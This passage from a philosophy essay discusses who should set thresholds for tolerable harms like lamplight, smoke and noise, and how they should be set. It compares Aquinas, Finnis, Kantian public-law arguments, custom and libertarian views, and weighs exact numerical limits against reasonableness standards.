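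To reach that point, however, they have to agree on the range. The hospital's purpose sets the lower limit for its doors, which must be over two feet high so that staff and patients can get through. People's need to sleep sets the upper limit on light at a bedroom window. If the stargazer can't tolerate more than 0.1 lux in his garden and the lamp's owner needs a light that casts at least 0.5 lux there to see her steps, no level suits both. The town must then decide whether astronomy matters more than a safe walk to the door. Aquinas could have accepted setting the range by people's needs, since his own example of a moral conclusion starts from a principle against harm. A defender of boundaries who borrows his idea would find this harder to justify.

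She could set the limits of the range using only harms that practically everyone wants to avoid, such as overheating or permanent loss of sleep, and leave the rest to choice. This is probably the most promising way to minimize judgments of harm, but it makes the range very wide. A town might then permit a light that nearly ruins its residents' evenings, and the level it chose would matter far more to them than which side of the road they drive on.

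Even the choice of which side of the road to drive on is open only at the start. *Finnis on "Determinatio" and Traditions of Practice* quotes the legal philosopher John Finnis as saying that lawmakers seldom face alternatives that are equally good, equally bad or impossible to compare. Where people already tend to drive on the left, they have built their cars, roads and street furniture to suit, and changing sides would waste all of that. He thinks lawmakers should give considerable weight to avoiding such waste and to people's need for stable and predictable rules. ICNIRP reasoned in much the same way when it kept its old safety factors for radio waves. These are sensible reasons to keep an existing number, but they have little to do with how the crossing affects the holder, and they favour whoever benefited from the number in the first place.

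### Who may choose

Friedman considered whether the holder or somebody who looks at the damage decides which crossings are significant. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant gave a different answer. He thought people have property rights without a state, but only public law can make those rights fully definite. Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* (2009) reconstructs the argument from the idea that a system of rights should give everyone equal freedom. Applying a right to a particular case requires a standard that isn't just one party's judgment. Without common institutions, people can't establish such a standard or enforce the property rights they acquire.

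Suppose a lamp's owner sincerely thinks that 2 lux is trivial, and his neighbour sincerely thinks it is far too much. If either imposes a figure, the other has to live by that person's judgment. Better people would still face this problem, and Ripstein quotes Kant's claim that such defects remain "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be". The remedy is an institution with moral powers that private people lack, such as a legislature that can fix a limit for both of them or a court that can apply it.

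Kantians differ over which defect matters most. Hanish (2019) notes that Ripstein's argument centres on the problem of one person imposing obligations on another, whereas the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron stresses that rights outside a state have no definite content. Waldron's argument bears more directly on thresholds, but Ripstein's better explains why the lamp's owner may not simply announce one. Both arguments mainly concern acquired rights, such as ownership of land. Kant thought that a person's right to her own body doesn't depend on acquiring anything, but she can't work out from that right alone how many specks of soot infringe it.

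In the Kantian argument, the reason to obey a limit is separate from the reasons for choosing it. Residents should keep to 1 lux because a public body with authority over all of them chose it, even if some of them think 2 lux would have been better. A person can accept this without agreeing about harm. But the members of that body need some basis for preferring 1 lux to 20, and they will probably ask how well people sleep. Under the argument they have the right to make this judgment about harm, but they still have to make it. The argument also doesn't immediately resolve the case of Sobel's islanders, who can't reach each other to set up a common legislature.

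### Letting custom decide

Custom can set a level where no legislature has. People on a street may come to expect porch lights until midnight and darkness afterwards, and a newcomer can learn this without knowing what the neighbours think about sleep.

Customs change, though, and people usually have reasons for changing them. Until the early nineteenth century, owners along American rivers had a right to the natural flow of the water, so nobody upstream could dam or divert it. The threshold was therefore close to zero. As industries that relied on water spread, a rule of reasonable use replaced this right. It let each owner take up to roughly an equal share if the use fitted normal practice and the community's needs. The new rule allowed mills, which was somewhat worse for people who wanted the river left alone. The people who changed the custom had to weigh these interests, even though a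 later owner can find out what the custom is without doing so.

Besides Gordon's worry about convention, libertarians who rely on custom to decide how much smoke is allowed have to answer Sobel's objection that custom also permits some taxes. The idea of a range suggests a possible reply, that custom has authority only where principle leaves the matter open, and that principle leaves lamplight open but not taxation. The libertarian then has to explain the difference without appealing to custom. Saying that a tax does more harm than a porch light would make the size of the harm decisive, and would permit a tax of one cent. Mack's distinction works better, because a government takes the money on purpose while the light reaches the neighbour's wall as a side effect. This seems a fair answer about taxes, but it doesn't settle how much smoke custom may permit, since a factory that poisons the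 whole valley also does so as a side effect.

Some libertarians may not need the reply. Sobel notes that the philosopher David Schmidtz seems to treat the usual libertarian conclusions about taxation and paternalism as much more negotiable. Someone who holds that view can let custom decide both questions, but can no longer use self-ownership as a simple proof that the taxes are wrong.

### A number or the word *reasonable*

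Whoever sets the threshold must choose between an exact level and a general standard. A town can forbid more than 1 lux at a bedroom window, or it can forbid unreasonable light and let a court decide what counts as unreasonable.

A numerical limit is easier to plan around than a reasonableness standard. An electrician can measure the light before she leaves, so the owner knows whether it complies. Aquinas and later writers on the rule of law thought that laws should be public, clear, stable and practicable, so that people can use them to guide their conduct, and a limit in lux does well on all four. A reasonableness standard does worse until courts have decided enough similar cases for people to see a pattern. Someone who installs the first floodlight in a village may find out only from a judge that it was too bright.

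Whether a numerical limit or a general ban on unreasonable light is cheaper depends on how many complaints there are. Suppose a county spends $200,000 on studies and hearings to set a numerical limit, after which an inspector can settle each complaint for $50. The general ban costs almost nothing to write, but each complaint costs $5,000 in lawyers' and judges' time. The numerical limit becomes cheaper overall at the 41st complaint. The county will probably get that many complaints about porch lights, but probably not about a laser sculpture on a hilltop.

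Numerical limits leave less room for judgment when someone applies them, but they make earlier judgments easier to overlook. Few people who see WHO's 53-decibel guideline for road noise would guess that it depends on a judgment about annoyance. With the word *reasonable*, it is at least clear that someone will have to weigh interests. But a judge who dislikes astronomers can call floodlights reasonable in case after case without revealing that bias, an opportunity that an inspector with a light meter doesn't have.

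A town can also combine the two by permitting anything below 0.5 lux, forbidding anything above 5, and asking a court to decide what is reasonable in between. This fits Flanigan's view of vague concepts quite well, since it gives definite answers only in the clear cases, and most owners would never need a lawyer. The stargazer could still object that both figures concern bedroom windows. A lamp that flashes all night at 0.4 lux would also be lawful, however badly it disturbed people, until the town added a limit on flashing.
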